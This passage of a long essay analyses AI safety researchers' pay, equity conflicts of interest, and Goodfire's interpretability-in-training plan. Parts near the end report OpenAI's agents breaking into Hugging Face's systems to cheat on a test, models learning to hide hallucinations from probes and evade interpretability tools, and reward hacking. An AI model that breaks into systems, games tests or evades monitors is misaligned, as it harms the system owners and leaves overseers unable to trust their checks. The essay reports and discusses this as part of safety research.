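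| Researcher's other wealth | Extra annual pay that replaces the options |
|---|---|
| $1 million | $51,000 |
| $10 million | $155,000 |
| $50 million | $223,000 |
| Any amount, if she is indifferent to risk | $257,000 |

The top of METR's ordinary researcher pay range is $50,000 higher than Goodfire's, which is almost exactly enough for the researcher with $1 million. The top of its cyberforensics range is about $179,000 higher than Goodfire's, which is enough for the researcher with $10 million as well.

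The options are more attractive to researchers who are rich or intend to donate the proceeds. A nonprofit would also find it harder to match a startup if the researcher rated its prospects more highly than in the example, but the odds there are already generous for a company with a few dozen staff. A well-funded nonprofit can therefore compete with a startup's pay for many researchers, though neither pays nearly as much as a lab.

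### Why money may still keep the best people away

Schons points out that the best candidates give up the most by joining a nonprofit. For example, suppose two lab researchers each earn a $400,000 salary, but one also gets $500,000 of stock a year and the other gets $3 million. If a nonprofit offers each $450,000, the first would take a 50% pay cut and the second an 87% cut.

METR's willingness to pay exceptional people more partly solves the problem, but METR would have to pay the stronger researcher $1.7 million to limit her pay cut to 50%. A few very large salaries could also cause trouble among the rest of the staff, especially since US charities must publish what they pay their top earners.

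Schons thinks a nonprofit can reasonably ask for a salary cut of at most about 50%. He combined the effects of moving to a less generous employer and to a smaller one. Carta's pay data suggest that going from the 90th percentile of pay to the 25th cuts salary by around 40%, and each step down in company size cuts it by roughly another 10%. His limit covers only salary, so METR's salaries easily meet it, and most of the loss in compensation comes from giving up stock.

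His other two complaints are about job security and prestige, not equity. Someone with a mortgage and children may turn down a job that has funding for only a year, while even startups usually raise enough for 18 to 24 months. An experienced person also wants a role that will look impressive later, with a real budget and people to manage. Donors could fix both problems by making larger grants for longer periods, and Schons thinks a nonprofit should have at least two years of money before it tries to hire such people.

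METR's founder, Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI in 2022, told Business Insider in August that METR could raise the money it needed but that a shortage of talent was holding it back (金融界, *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境*, 2026). METR had 35 people at the time and was offering up to $503,000.

Barnes wanted to make the team many times larger. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs had signed an open letter warning that AI progress might outrun people's ability to control it. If one in 37 of them had joined METR, its staff would have doubled. Many signatories would have lacked the right skills, and some probably thought they could do more good inside a lab. Still, plenty of lab employees are evidently worried about the risks and haven't taken jobs at nonprofits.

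METR could raise its pay to attract more applicants, but if it had to raise everyone's pay to do so, the new people would cost far more than their own salaries. Suppose METR pays all 35 staff $450,000, and that paying everyone $1.9 million would let it hire 35 more. Its annual bill, including the tax on pay above $1 million, would rise from about $16 million to $146 million, or $3.7 million for each additional person.

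University researchers face a similar pull from industry. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) cites a model based on nearly seven million papers. In the model, highly cited AI researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry within a year than ten-year veterans with average citations. This fits Schons's view that employers with weak pay lose their best people first, although companies also have computing power and data that universities lack.

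Schneier and Sanders nevertheless advise universities and mission-driven labs not to compete on pay. They want institutions to spread salaries more evenly and limit the growth of star professors' pay, because they think large teams do the most important science. One reader of Schneier's blog objected that companies pay stars so much because a star can improve a whole team, and that much of the most innovative work now happens in companies. This objection is serious for an organisation like METR, where one person who knows how a lab trains and monitors its models could be worth several who don't.

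### Researchers who left anyway

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 and announced that he would join METR. He explained why in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). He thinks competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, and that the public won't support slowing down while "the frontier is invisible to everyone outside the companies". METR would let him work on independent checks of what the companies are doing.

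Josh Engels also left Google to do independent safety research, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026). His departure and Benton's became news in the same week as Coxon's resignation from Anthropic.

Benton is a clearer example of a direct move from a frontier lab's safety team than any of the 18 people at Goodfire whose backgrounds are public. Less than three months before Anthropic's stock market listing, he left for an employer that couldn't offer him shares, giving up any stock that hadn't vested.

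Benton doesn't mention pay, and people who resign on principle rarely do. He may have owned enough vested stock that the pay cut hardly mattered, or he may have been willing to accept the loss. Either way, METR didn't need equity to recruit him. An alignment startup that wanted him would have had to offer a similar chance to hold the labs to account, and stock options seem unlikely to have helped with that.

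In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He founded the safety nonprofit LawZero, one of the employers that would benefit if people followed his advice. He appeals to conscience, and his argument applies equally to joining a nonprofit, a university or a startup. If many lab staff moved to nonprofits after reading it, that would suggest they had needed persuasion more than money, but two months after publication it is too early to tell.

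Researchers also leave nonprofits for frontier labs, as Heimersheim did when he moved from FAR.AI to DeepMind. Such moves attract little attention, so counting only well-publicized departures would make nonprofits look better at recruiting than they are.

### How much pay will scientists give up?

Economists have measured how much money scientists will give up for more freedom in their research. Simply comparing the pay of scientists with and without this freedom gives misleading results, because the best scientists tend to get both more freedom and more money.

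Suppose a star scientist has two offers, $160,000 from a company that lets its scientists publish and $200,000 from one that doesn't. The star would have to take a 20% pay cut to be able to publish. But if a weaker candidate has only one offer, $100,000 from the second company, that company's offers average $150,000, so the freedom to publish appears to come with higher pay.

*Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004) studied biologists who had received several job offers before accepting one, and compared each person's offers with one another so that differences in ability between people couldn't distort the result. Jobs that gave scientists more freedom to take part in science paid less. The pattern held when Stern left out academic jobs, but it depended critically on comparing offers made to the same person. According to Schneier and Sanders, industry jobs that allow publishing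 pay roughly 20% less than similar jobs that prohibit it.

Willingness to take a 20% pay cut is not nearly enough to explain a move from OpenAI to METR. A researcher who would give up 20% of $1.9 million would still want $1.52 million, more than two and a half times the top of METR's highest advertised range.

But percentages may be a poor guide when pay is this high. A biologist who gives up a fifth of an ordinary salary may have to live in a smaller house. Someone whose pay falls from $1.9 million to $500,000 loses far more money but is still very well paid, so the loss may be easier to bear. The biologists in Stern's study were also choosing between offers at the start of their careers, and none of them had to give up stock that might triple in value.

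The people nonprofits most want to find may also differ from the average. *The Price of Silence*, based on a survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, reports very large differences in how much extra pay they would want for an industry job that restricts publishing. Some would give up publishing for no extra pay. Those who saw publications mainly as a way to get better jobs wanted less than those who wanted to advance knowledge. More able and better-trained scientists wanted more.

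The finding about ability counts somewhat against Schons's argument. The best researchers lose the most money by joining a nonprofit, but they may also value the freedom most. A nonprofit with 35 staff needs only a few dozen unusual people who will accept a 70% cut, and Benton appears to be one. To grow, METR will have to appeal to more people with ordinary preferences.

METR's advantage over a startup is that it can publish an unflattering assessment of a lab's model without worrying that the lab is a customer or might buy the company. General freedom to publish doesn't always favour nonprofits, since most of a startup's researchers could presumably publish too.

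### Donated lab stock

Lab employees who got rich from their shares could fund nonprofit salaries. Earlier estimates put the holdings of Anthropic's 600 wealthiest employees at $60 billion or more. If they gave away 1% of that, the $600 million could pay all 35 of METR's staff $1.9 million each a year, including the tax, for about eight years. It could instead pay 150 researchers $500,000 each a year for as long, not counting computing and office costs.

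US tax law favors donating shares over selling them and donating the cash. Suppose an early employee bought shares for $2.91 each, about what they were worth at the time, and now has $1 million of stock at the listing price of $83. Nearly all of it is profit. If she sells the shares first and pays 30% tax on the gain, she has about $710,000 left to donate. If she has held them for more than a year and gives them directly to a charity, the charity receives the whole $1 million and owes no tax when it sells. She can also usually deduct the shares' full value from her taxable income, up to an annual limit.

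The lock-up may delay some of this money. Lock-up agreements commonly let holders give shares away only if the recipient accepts the same restrictions, so a charity might own shares that it can't yet sell to pay salaries. The larger share releases after Anthropic's 2026 results should make giving easier, and any employer match would add to the total.

Donated stock doesn't seem necessary to explain METR's current pay. METR was offering more than $500,000 in August 2026, three months before Anthropic's listing, and Barnes was already confident about raising money. Some of METR's funding may have come from people who sold lab shares in earlier tender offers. If a shortage of talent limits METR's hiring at its current pay, new donations will help mainly by letting it raise salaries or letting less wealthy nonprofits match its pay.

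A nonprofit that relies on donated shares is exposed to swings in their price, and Anthropic's stock swung widely in its first two weeks. If the nonprofit hired people based on the value of shares it hadn't sold, a bad week could leave it short of a third of its payroll. It would also profit whenever the lab's valuation rose, which is awkward for an organisation that evaluates the lab's models. Selling donated shares as soon as possible solves both problems.

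The donors' own holdings are harder to deal with. If a critical report lowered Anthropic's share price by 1%, the 600 wealthiest employees would together lose $600 million on paper, as much as the gift in the example. This could influence a nonprofit even if no donor made a threat, because its managers can work out who might not give again.

On the other hand, an employee who donates to an evaluator presumably wants it to find problems, especially if she came from the AI safety community, as many of Anthropic's early staff did. Hundreds of separate donors would also have less control than one foundation. Several years of funding, paid upfront and without conditions, would further protect the nonprofit and give recruits the job security that Schons thinks they need.

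METR already depends on the labs for things that donations can't buy. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics* explains that it has begun placing researchers inside frontier labs to investigate incidents and test how the labs monitor their AI agents. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, office space and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). This access makes METR a much better alternative for researchers who would otherwise stay at a lab to be near the most capable models.

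Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings from what it publishes. Ottenheimer, a harsh critic of METR, raises a similar objection to its investigation of an incident involving OpenAI's agents. METR worked at OpenAI's offices on data that OpenAI had assembled and used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI had donated. OpenAI could also demand redactions, and METR accepted some of OpenAI's suggestions about emphasis and tone.

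Some of these terms may have been unavoidable, because investigators need to see the evidence and a lab has legitimate secrets to protect. With more money, METR could have paid for its own computing, but it would still have needed OpenAI's permission to see the records.

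## Does owning equity change what researchers are willing to work on?

A researcher who owns shares in her employer has a conflict of interest whenever she chooses a project, because her findings could lower the share price. Similarly, a donor who funds METR with lab stock loses money if a METR report lowers the lab's share price. So the claim that researchers paid in shares stay free to do alignment work could be false even if no manager tells anyone to drop a project.

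### Two projects and one share price

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) set out the standard model of this problem. Incentive pay can make people work harder, but it also moves their attention from one task to another. One of the paper's examples is a school that pays teachers according to test scores. Critics of such schemes expect teachers to spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity and creative thinking.

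In the simplest version of the model, a worker enjoys her job up to a certain number of hours and doesn't mind which of two tasks she does. On a fixed salary, she will divide her time however her employer asks. If the employer adds even a small bonus for the task it can measure, she puts all her time into that task, because every hour on the other one costs her some bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the unmeasured task is essential, the employer does best to pay no bonus, even if the worker doesn't mind risk.

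Equity rewards a researcher for raising the share price, much as pay tied to test scores rewards a teacher for raising scores. Suppose she works at an alignment startup with two projects. One is a tool that customers will buy, and a year of her work on it would add $10 million to the company's value. The other is a search for dangerous behaviour in widely used models, which would protect people outside the company but add nothing to its value.

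Alignment researchers care which task they do, and many would choose the risk project for its own sake. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that teachers would teach some higher-level thinking without extra pay. Suppose the researcher would give up $400 to spend a first day on the risk project, and steadily less for each further day, reaching zero on the last of the year's 250 working days. On a fixed salary, she spends the whole year on the risk project. With shares, she switches to the tool once another day of risk work is worth less to her than what a day on the tool would add to the value of her shares.

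The next table uses the two illustrative startup grants from earlier, after dilution, and the average Anthropic employee's holding at the listing.

| Researcher | Share of the company | Her gain from a day on the tool | Days a year on the risk project |
|---|---|---|---|
| No equity | 0% | $0 | 250 |
| Average Anthropic employee | 0.0029% | $1 | 249 |
| February 2026 startup recruit | 0.048% | $19 | 238 |
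| April 2025 startup recruit | 0.264% | $106 | 184 |
| Startup founder | 10% | $4,000 | 0 |

The April 2025 recruit gives up about a quarter of her risk work, while the lab employee hardly changes her plans. The lab employee's stock is worth far more, but she owns such a small share of the company that her own project barely affects her wealth. This result assumes that a year of her work adds $10 million to the lab's value. If it added $1 billion, she would spend only 177 days on the risk project, slightly fewer than the early startup recruit.

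Some safety research also makes a model more useful or keeps the company out of trouble, so researchers who own shares gain from doing it. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Better use of human feedback, which also makes chatbots more helpful, accounted for 39% of the papers, and interpretability for 24%. Only one paper created simple examples of deceptive AI to test safety techniques on, and none dealt with the dangers of AI systems interacting with each other. Delaney and colleagues did not expect the companies' incentives to work on either topic to increase much.

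This is roughly what the two-task model predicts, but it's weak evidence about equity, because a lab that paid only salaries would still want customers and a good reputation. By design, the study also left out the values of the labs' employees, and it couldn't count unpublished work.

### What colleagues want from each other

A shareholder usually has much more at stake in her colleagues' work than in her own. If the April 2025 recruit spends a year on the tool and adds $10 million to the company's value, she gains $26,400. If all 50 researchers at her company each add that much, she gains $1.3 million.

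She can influence her colleagues in small ways without giving anything up, such as by being enthusiastic about a product idea in a meeting, asking harder questions about a study that would delay a sale, or recommending the job candidate who likes building things. No single remark moves the share price much either, so someone calculating strictly wouldn't bother. But people often come to believe what suits them without calculating, and this is harder to notice when everyone in the room would gain from the same answer. New recruits then learn what counts as good work from colleagues who all own shares in the same company.

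This argument is plausible but rests on reasoning rather than measurement. A founder's influence is easier to see, because with 10% of the company she has the strongest financial reason to prefer the tool, and she decides what many other people work on.

### Should risk evaluators get cash?

A single employee who decides whether a model is safe to release can matter a great deal. If an evaluator's warning delayed a launch and lowered Anthropic's share price by 1%, the average employee would lose about $439,000 on paper.

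Labs pay nearly all their staff substantially in equity, including the people who judge whether new models are safe to build and release. Those people stand to lose huge sums if they warn that a model is unsafe. In *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* (2024), Adam Scholl called this an extreme conflict of interest and argued that labs could avoid it simply by paying them in cash.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer who can divide many tasks between two workers should give the easily measured tasks to one and the rest to the other, then offer the first stronger incentives. This supports giving shares to product teams, whose work is easier to measure, and paying evaluators a salary.

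In the discussion that followed, one commenter agreed that labs should pay evaluators in cash but raised the best objection they knew of. They argued that if evaluators own shares, a warning costs them money, so other people have more reason to believe it.

Owning shares can make evaluators' warnings more credible but also lead them to miss more dangerous models. Suppose a lab tests 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous. Evaluators on salary flag nine of the dangerous models and five safe ones. Evaluators with shares wait until they're very sure, so they flag six of the dangerous models and one safe one. The shareholders' warnings are more credible because six out of seven are right, compared with nine out of 14, but they miss four dangerous models instead of one.

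The objection therefore holds only where managers ignore warnings they don't find credible enough. If the main problem is that evaluators keep quiet, shares make it worse. An evaluator paid only a salary can also send a costly signal by resigning. And if an evaluator is known not to care about money, losing it doesn't signal much, though people may trust her because she doesn't care about it.

The commenter also suggested that staff would see evaluators with ordinary pay packages as part of their own group and would be more likely to respect an expensive decision. Another reader answered that a company's response to a risk estimate shouldn't depend on how loyal the evaluator seems, and that if it does, the company's risk management is broken. The first commenter agreed but didn't expect companies to fix this. The point about group membership is fair, but it's a better argument for seating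 evaluators with everyone else than for giving them stock, since many colleagues wouldn't know how an evaluator was paid.

Cost is a lab's weakest objection to replacing risk evaluators' equity with cash, because only a small fraction of staff evaluate risks. If OpenAI had 50 evaluators, replacing its average stock grant would cost $75 million a year, a little over 1% of what it gives all its employees in stock. One reader had estimated an extra $600 million a year for a lab with a thousand mid-level technical staff. The reader accepted that only evaluators' equity would need replacing, but pointed out that the lab would have to define who is an evaluator, and that people might become reluctant to move into the role.

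The cost objection is much stronger for an alignment startup, where most researchers' main job may be finding out what is wrong with AI models. If the startup paid all of them in cash, it would give up the recruiting tool that supporters of equity value highly.

Paying evaluators in cash also doesn't remove the shares they already own, and anyone can now buy Anthropic stock. US financial auditors follow a stricter rule, which bars the audit firm, the people working on the audit and their immediate families from owning any of the client's shares. The client still pays the audit firm's fees, so auditors have a financial reason to keep the client happy. The rule is a precedent for Scholl's proposal, but it doesn't show how much owning shares would have changed the auditors' judgment.

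### Chief executives and misreported earnings

Economists have tried to measure whether equity makes people less honest by studying company accounts. Bergstresser and Philippon's *CEO incentives and earnings management* (2006) examined accruals in about 8,900 annual observations of US companies from 1994 to 2000. Accruals are the part of reported profit that doesn't match the year's cash flow. They depend partly on judgment, such as estimates of how many customers will fail to pay their bills, so large accruals can be a sign that managers have moved profit from one year to another.

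Bergstresser and Philippon scored each chief executive by dividing the executive's gain from a 1% rise in the share price by the sum of that gain, salary and bonus. An executive with $1 million in salary and bonus who would gain $500,000 scores 33%. Among companies with less than $1 billion in assets, a quarter of chief executives scored below 8.3% and a quarter above 34.5%. A score of 34.5% rather than 8.3% was associated with accruals that were larger by 3% of the company's assets, or 2% after adjusting for other differences between companies. This is a substantial difference, since accruals averaged about 9% of assets. The link was much weaker at larger companies.

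Many lab employees would score as high as these chief executives. On a $400,000 salary, the average Anthropic employee would have scored 52% at the listing, and an employee with $10 million of stock would have scored 20%. The April 2025 startup recruit would score 8% if the company were valued at $1.25 billion and 25% at $5 billion. But a chief executive can try to lift the share price by changing what the company reports, and most researchers have no comparable way to do so.

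*The impact of performance-based compensation on misreporting* (Burns and Kedia, 2006) compared large US companies that had to correct their accounts, in 266 cases from 1995 to 2002, with other large US companies. Misreporting was more common where the value of the chief executive's options was more sensitive to the share price. There was no such link for ordinary shares, restricted stock or cash pay.

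Findings are less consistent than these two papers suggest. *Chief Executive Officer Equity Incentives and Accounting Irregularities* (Armstrong, Jagolinzer and Larcker, 2010) reviewed ten studies, eight of which found some link between equity and misreporting. Even studies with similar data disagreed. One difficulty is that companies don't grant equity at random. A volatile, fast-growing company might give its chief executive more equity and also be more likely to have accounting problems, without one causing the other.

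Armstrong, Jagolinzer and Larcker used data from 2001 to 2005 to form 4,559 pairs of chief executives in similar circumstances but with different amounts of equity. They then checked for corrected accounts, lawsuits and action by the US securities regulator. The chief executives with more equity were no more likely to have these problems, and some evidence suggested they had slightly fewer.

Armstrong, Larcker and colleagues (2013) later offered an explanation for the mixed results in *The Relation Between Equity Incentives and Misreporting*. Misreporting may raise the share price, but the price can collapse if investors find out, so a manager with a lot of plain shares has plenty to lose. An option whose exercise price is close to the share price still gains from a rise but has little value to lose in a fall. The study found that misreporting was more common among managers who gained from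 bigger swings in the price. Once it accounted for this, how much they gained from a higher price made no further difference. The pattern also held within the same company over time.

If the same is true of researchers, the type of equity could matter more than the amount. An early Anthropic employee who can buy an $83 share for $2.91 is in nearly the same position as a shareholder, and a scandal could cost her a fortune. A new recruit at a startup can gain a lot if the company exaggerates how well its safety tool works. If customers find out, she loses options that might have expired worthless anyway. Startup options could therefore be worse for honesty than a lab's restricted stock units.

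### Ordinary employees who might speak up

Most of the evidence concerns executives, and it may not apply to other staff. Holderness et al. (2019), in *Rank and file equity compensation and earnings management*, warn that ordinary employees differ from executives in ways that probably affect how they respond to equity.

The closest comparison with an alignment researcher is probably an employee who notices misconduct and must decide whether to report it. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) found that companies granted ordinary employees more options while misreporting than in other years. The sample covered 663 firms that faced litigation over misreporting between 1996 and 2011, according to Fortune (2017). These firms granted 14% more options during the misreporting than firms that had not been accused, and their grants fell by 32%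 once it ended. Firms that avoided a whistleblower had granted 78% more options than those exposed by an insider.

Call and colleagues concluded that companies use options to give employees a reason to stay quiet. Sloan, an accounting researcher, called the evidence "largely circumstantial" in a published discussion of their paper. The data don't show what any employee knew or why she stayed quiet. A company that hides its problems well might also look successful, which would make it easier to hire people with options. Its employees would then have both more options and less to report.

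Equity could also make some employees more willing to speak up. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* sets out the argument that long-term owners should want to stop a fraud before it gets out of control. An alignment researcher with four years of unvested stock has a similar reason to prevent an accident that would ruin the company. But critics worry most about harm that falls on people outside the company and never affects the share price, and her stock gives her no reason to prevent that.

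Salaried researchers who care about a mission may also be biased. In *Cheating for the Cause*, Hobson, Sommerfeldt and Wang (2018) ran experiments in which people could misreport to benefit a social mission. In a nonprofit setting, those who received performance-based pay were less likely to misreport. Performance pay isn't the same as equity, and an experiment is very different from a research career. Still, a researcher who believes her safety method could save many lives might overstate her results even if she owns no equity.

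### Different people or different behaviour?

Suppose a startup finds that its researchers with the most stock options also do the most product work. The options may have changed what they wanted to work on (an influence effect), or people who already liked product work may have been more willing to accept options (a selection effect). If the cause is influence, the startup could get more risk research by changing how it pays its current staff, but if it's selection, it would have to hire different people.

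Equity could harm research by influencing who joins a startup, even if it never changed anyone's mind. Shares appeal most to people who are optimistic about the company, and someone who thinks it will be worth $5 billion because its interpretability methods work may also be too easily convinced by evidence that they work.

The accounting studies can't separate the two effects for AI researchers, since none of them followed AI researchers. These comparisons would help:

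| What to compare | If equity attracts different people | If equity changes behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Views about AI risk before any job offer | People who later choose equity already differ | No difference |
| Projects before and after the share price triples | No change | More work that supports the price |
| Projects before and after staff sell most of their stock | No change | Some return to work that doesn't pay |

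Anthropic could make the second comparison with records it probably has. Stock granted in February 2026 had more than tripled in value by the listing, and the recruits who received it couldn't have known how far the price would rise. If those recruits changed projects as the price rose, and similar staff with little stock didn't, that would be good evidence that equity influenced what they worked on. Comparing people who sell with people who don't is less reliable, because someone who has lost faith in the company is more likely to sell.

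### The 2023 letter at OpenAI

OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on Friday, November 17, 2023. By the end of Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him, according to *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (The Irish Times, 2023).

Many of the OpenAI employees who threatened to leave had money at stake. Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, reported that employees were in the middle of a tender offer at an $86 billion valuation, due to close in early December. The buyers hadn't yet sent the money, and Shontell considered the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. She also understood that one of OpenAI's venture capital investors had helped draft the employees' letter. The private market for OpenAI's shares dried up after Altman's firing, with hundreds of millions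 of dollars of sales still pending, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*.

In the letter itself, the signers gave a different reason. They called the board "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and accused it of lacking care for the mission and the employees, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had fired Altman, later said that employees had been led to believe they had only two choices, bring him back or see the company destroyed. An employee who believed that could have signed to save her shares, her research or her colleagues' jobs.

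Business Insider later interviewed current and former employees. According to Wccftech's summary of its report, one former employee called the threat to join Microsoft a bluff, and others had felt pressure to sign. They didn't want to move partly because they would have lost their equity and the tender offer. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023), which draws on the same interviews, also reports that staff thought Microsoft was slow and bureaucratic.

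Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher at OpenAI, didn't sign the letter. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner agreed that the board should resign, but objected that the letter didn't ask for an independent board to replace it. He too noticed pressure to sign.

Mira Murati signed the letter. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that in 2026 she testified in a lawsuit that Altman had once falsely told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. If he told her this before the letter, she presumably wanted him back for some reason other than complete trust in him.

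Money almost certainly influenced some of the signers, but we can't tell from the letter how many. Because 97% of the staff signed, employees with millions of dollars at stake must have signed at about the same rate as those with almost nothing to sell. The order in which they signed would be more informative. If the employees with the most shares in the tender offer signed in the first few hours, and recent recruits signed only after most of their colleagues had, that would suggest that the early signers were motivated by money and the later ones by social pressure.

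The letter was also about who should run the company, which is very different from choosing between research projects. It is better evidence for the argument about shared norms, because almost everyone took the side that protected the shares and several people felt pressured to join them.

Lab employees have also taken positions that could cost them money. In July 2026, 1,300 of them warned that AI progress might outrun human control, even though most presumably owned lab stock that a slowdown could make less valuable. They were a minority of the labs' staff, however, and they had little to lose by signing unless the warning worked.

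## What happens when a frontier lab is the startup's likely customer or buyer?

Startup employees make money from their shares only when somebody buys them. In a tender offer, the buyers are investors who hope to resell at a higher price, so they also need the company to eventually go public or be acquired.

Taking an alignment startup public would be hard. Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, said in a March 2026 episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Don't Fight Backprop*, that the company's deals start in the seven figures. If stock market investors valued such a company at 20 times its annual revenue, it would need $250 million of revenue to be worth $5 billion, or 125 customers paying $2 million each. A frontier lab might pay the same price for a company with very little revenue, because the lab wants the team's knowledge for its own models.

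The labs need knowledge of interpretability more than they used to. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team has turned from long-term science towards work that could help within 18 months. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so researchers need tools to examine what happens inside them. The labs also have more incidents to investigate, and explaining them often requires knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

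If a lab buys an alignment startup, it may get back people who had left the labs. Buyers commonly swap unvested options for their own stock and keep the vesting schedule. At a $5 billion sale in November 2026, the April 2025 Goodfire recruit from the earlier example would have had about $5.2 million vested and $8 million unvested. To collect the $8 million, she would probably have had to work another 29 months for the buyer. If the buyer had been OpenAI, Nick Cammarata, who left OpenAI before joining Goodfire, could have become its employee again.

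People also move from startups to labs without an acquisition. Thariq Shihipar, the Claude Code engineer whose departure from Anthropic was in the news in November, wrote or co-wrote a December 2024 research post listed on Goodfire's *Understand + Edit + Interpret AI*. If he was on Goodfire's staff at the time, he moved from an alignment startup to product work at a lab.

### Goodfire's plan to shape training

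In February 2026, the month Goodfire raised $150 million, its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, set out a research plan in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. He wants to use interpretability to control what a model learns from each piece of training data, an approach he calls intentional design.

McGrath gives the example of a text in which a model does maths while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts makes the model better at maths, but it also makes the model talk like a pirate all the time. Interpretability tools can split the change that a text would make to the model into labelled parts, so a developer could keep the maths and drop the pirate talk. Simply deleting the pirate part fails because the model learns it another way. McGrath writes that better methods exist, and that the same approach could one day stop a model from picking up dangerous habits.

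Goodfire's first demonstration dealt with hallucinations, the false statements that models make up. It used a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity and estimates whether the model is hallucinating. If developers adjust a model directly to lower the probe's reading, the model can learn to hide that activity and keep hallucinating. Goodfire instead ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model and gave the model in training only a score. To cheat, the model would have had to find wording that fooled the probe, and in this experiment it was apparently easier to stop hallucinating. The probe still worked on the model after training.

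Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed using interpretability to check finished models for faults that other methods miss. Using it in training as well creates a harder problem, because a good result on that check means much less if developers have already trained the model to satisfy the same tools. McGrath suggests using fast tools that need little compute in training and keeping slower, more thorough ones for the check. He concedes that this separation is weaker if both kinds of tool rely on the same assumptions about how models work.

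### The argument on LessWrong

Critics on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, thought the plan would make interpretability harder. They expected models trained against these tools to learn to evade them, hiding problems developers could have caught before. One commenter argued that choosing between parts of a training update would help only if researchers understood every part, since the model would otherwise learn the unwanted lesson through the parts they didn't understand. Another thought some ways of linking interpretability to rewards could be safe, but nobody yet had a good theory of which ones.

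The hallucination experiment partly answers the critics, but Goodfire could check its results by having another model search the web for the facts. There's no similar way to check whether a model intends to deceive its developers, which is the case that matters most. Balsam said in March that, at the current level of understanding, he wouldn't recommend using the method to make a model less deceptive.

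One critic asked whether the leading labs would be among Goodfire's main customers. McGrath thought this highly unlikely. He argued that a lab would want exclusive use of the technology, so a single deal would have to be enormous. A deal that large would give the lab more reason to do the work itself, and it already has people with the right skills. Goodfire would also struggle to build its methods into a lab's training system without revealing how they work.

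The critic replied that an acquisition would avoid most of these problems, and expected Goodfire to end up serving a lab that way.

McGrath wouldn't promise that Goodfire would refuse the leading labs as customers. He said it might want to sell them tools for monitoring models in use, which he considered almost certainly harmless. He added that a good alignment method is worthless if nobody uses it on the models that matter, and admitted that he hadn't worked out how Goodfire's methods would reach those models. He said he would endorse using intentional design in a frontier training run only if there were a strong solution to the testing problem, and he committed Goodfire to not working on self-improving superintelligence.

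In The Cognitive Revolution interview, he added that he would first want serious auditing games, in which one team gives a model a hidden fault and another tries to find it. If auditors found the fault in eight out of ten ordinary models but only four out of ten trained with Goodfire's method, the method would have made models harder to check, even if they behaved better in ordinary use.

Goodfire's staff own shares that could gain a lot of value if a lab adopted the method, so they have a financial interest in how such tests turn out. The critic thought the science was worth doing but that Goodfire wasn't the best organisation to do it, partly because of its commercial focus. Balsam answers this kind of worry by saying that Goodfire also sells monitoring, so it would damage its own business if it made models impossible to monitor. That gives the company a good reason to be careful with its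 customers' models, though it would lose much less than the public if a method failed inside a frontier lab.

The critic's other reason for distrust was that Goodfire had asked employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, some of them secret. McGrath called the point fair. He said the agreements were no longer in Goodfire's default paperwork, declined to give details, and accepted that the company would lose some trust as a result.

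Changing the default paperwork protects new employees but doesn't by itself release anyone who has already signed. McGrath didn't say whether Goodfire had released them, as OpenAI did with most of its former staff in 2024. There is no sign that Goodfire threatened to take back vested equity, which was the worst part of OpenAI's terms. Still, if a former employee thinks sales have distorted the research, outsiders may never hear about it.

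Goodfire also keeps some of its research unpublished. McGrath gave both commercial and safety reasons, and said the secrecy didn't come naturally to him as a scientist. Both reasons may be sincere, but outsiders can't tell which applies to a given result.

### OpenAI's offer and the work that followed

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how to cheat on a test. The Information reported that as OpenAI's staff tried to understand that summer's security breaches, its leaders, including Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times about a partnership and about buying the company for more than $5 billion.

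On September 17, Goodfire published *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), which studies the same kind of failure. The paper opens with the Hugging Face break-in and describes probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire may have chosen the topic because a potential buyer needed the research, or because the incident had just shown how dangerous the problem was. If the project began before July, the buyer's needs probably don't explain the choice.

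The talks ended without a sale. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) repeats a report that Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable otherwise. This could mean that Goodfire thought it would do more good as an independent company, or that it expected a higher price later.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations whose staff would work inside OpenAI, along with Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. Goodfire's researchers will use Goodfire's platform to look inside OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor training runs, find faults in them and improve alignment. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

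Some of the other assessors have promised the public more:

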